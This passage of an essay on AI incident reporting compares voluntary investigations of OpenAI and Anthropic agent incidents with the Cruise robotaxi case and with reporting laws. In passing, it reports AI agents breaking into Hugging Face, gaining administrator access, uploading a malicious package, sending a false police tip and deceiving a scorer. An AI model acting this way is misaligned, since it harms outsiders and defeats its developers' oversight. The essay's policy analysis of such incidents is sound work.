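The investigators called the exercise "an excellent precedent", and there is a good case for that view. As far as is publicly known, no law required OpenAI to let them investigate. OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They then contradicted OpenAI's public explanation of the incident, and OpenAI let them publish. Without them, the public would have had only OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts.

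Critics reply that an investigation shouldn't be called independent if the company under investigation chose the dates, agreed on the questions and could remove text. They doubt that other industries would accept the label. They also argue that OpenAI gets credit for openness while the investigators depend on its goodwill for access to the next incident.

METR's own standard partly supports the critics. According to The Decoder, METR said in July that a thorough investigation would require the ability to run all the models involved, complete transcripts or environments, and interviews with staff. It also acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the investigators got nearly complete transcripts and spoke to staff, but they had only six days and couldn't run the main model. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), a brief from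 the AI governance think tank GovAI, similarly says that recent voluntary investigations identified concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

The critics are right about the label, but dismissing the findings too would be a mistake. The report provides strong evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July but almost none of how well OpenAI behaved.

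The next agreement was better, at least on paper. In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate its four test incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who could share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed. Anthropic could therefore have refused an extension, although it said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

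### Publishing the transcript and the corrections

Anthropic also published the full transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package. This helps a sceptical reader more than an assurance of good faith would, because anyone can check whether the model wrote what Anthropic says it wrote, and argue for a different reading. Anthropic chose the run it considered most concerning, whereas a company that wanted to mislead readers could publish only flattering examples.

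One transcript can't confirm everything about four incidents that involved seven runs, and readers can't use it to check the replays on which Anthropic based much of its analysis. Readers should also be more cautious about the company's reassurances, such as its claim that this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, than about its description of what happened in the run.

Anthropic's corrections were also easy to find. The note of 10 September gives the wrong and right versions of the two details it changed. Both corrections made the incidents look milder. A day earlier, however, Anthropic had withdrawn its July explanation and replaced it with a more damaging one. Without that change, the two corrections might look like an attempt to play down the incidents. If an author's corrections all favour the author, readers should ask who is looking for errors that made the author look better.

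OpenAI handled this less well. Its July notice has dated updates at the top, including a link to the August findings. But the original text below still says that "all evidence" suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". Someone who follows an old link and skips the updates will be left with an explanation the company has since qualified.

### What Cruise left out

A report can mislead without containing a false sentence, as Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, showed in 2023. On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

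Cruise had to report the crash to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The written report it filed the next day described the collision but not the dragging, which Cruise employees already knew about. This omission made it seem that a human driver had simply caused a collision that the robotaxi could hardly have avoided. Readers of the report could not learn from it that the robotaxi had also failed to recognise that a person was trapped beneath it, a failure that other cars running the same software might repeat.

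California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate. In January 2024 the firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It also reported that employees had meant to inform officials by playing a video of the crash rather than describing it, but that connection problems had sometimes interfered. It didn't find that they had set out to mislead anyone.

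The safety regulator fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024. Two months later, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 in a deal with federal prosecutors that let it avoid a trial. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The law firm's report was unflattering and mostly useful, although Cruise had paid for it. Its finding on intent deserved the least weight, because Cruise had the most to lose on that question. Asking for the complete video, which showed the dragging, would have been the quickest way to catch the original omission.

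### How the law affects what companies write

Cruise had to file a report because a federal order covered crashes involving automated vehicles. AI developers' reporting duties are newer and less consistent, and the Hugging Face incident fell under some but not others.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. As enacted, it covers four kinds:

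- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

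According to GovAI, state officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold. Nobody was hurt, so only the last kind comes close, and whether it applies is largely a matter of judgement. A company near such a threshold has a reason to emphasise that its agents were deceiving a scorer and not people. The outside investigators found the same in this case, but readers should notice when a report's key phrases closely follow the wording of a statute.

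OpenAI did notify the authorities in the European Union. GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share their lessons with the rest of the industry. Officials may therefore learn a lot that engineers at other labs never do.

The US federal government moved quickly in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed its models' actions on live websites. According to Hoefer, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, three agencies published the detailed but voluntary guidance that defines "control incidents". When Hoefer wrote in early November, the task force's demand sounded mandatory but still had no published process.

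The guidance asks for the right things, including tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and an after-action report. It also counts an event as an incident even if it affects nobody outside the developer. By that definition, OpenAI would probably have had an incident to report on 26 June, when agents gained administrator access to its package server, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

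"Immediately" also needs a starting point. Hoefer notes that the delay in reporting the false police tip can be measured in at least three ways. Anthropic told the police fairly soon after discovering the tip, but long after its model sent it. A deadline that runs from discovery can reward a company for not looking very hard, unless the law also requires it to monitor its agents.

### Confidential reports and public ones

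People report more candidly when the report can't be used against them. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names and publishes what others can learn. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. GovAI recommends testing similar "safe harbor" arrangements for AI, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly.

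The drawback of confidentiality is that the official who reads a report may be the only person who learns from it. California has tried to compromise with SB 53, which exempts incident reports from the state's public records law but requires the emergency services office to publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

AI incident reports will be much harder to anonymize than aviation reports. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. The sentence "During a hacking test, a developer's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models" contains no names, yet everyone in the field would know who the developer was. An official who removed enough detail to hide the developer would also remove most of what an engineer could use.

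It might be better to protect people and publish the decisions they made. Other laboratories can learn from the decision to let OpenAI's test continue after the alert of 27 June without knowing who made it. Any legal protection should also depend on the report being complete, so a company that leaves out a fact as important as the dragging should lose that protection.

Confidentiality is most valuable for near misses that outsiders would otherwise never hear about, such as an agent that gets out of its sandbox and does nothing. Without it, a company has little reason to report one. Once agents have reached someone else's systems, the company gains less from secrecy, because the victim may publish first. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Similarly, the protections in NASA's system don't cover accidents or crimes. An equivalent rule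 for AI would let companies report near misses confidentially but require a public report, within a fixed period, whenever an agent has acted against outsiders.
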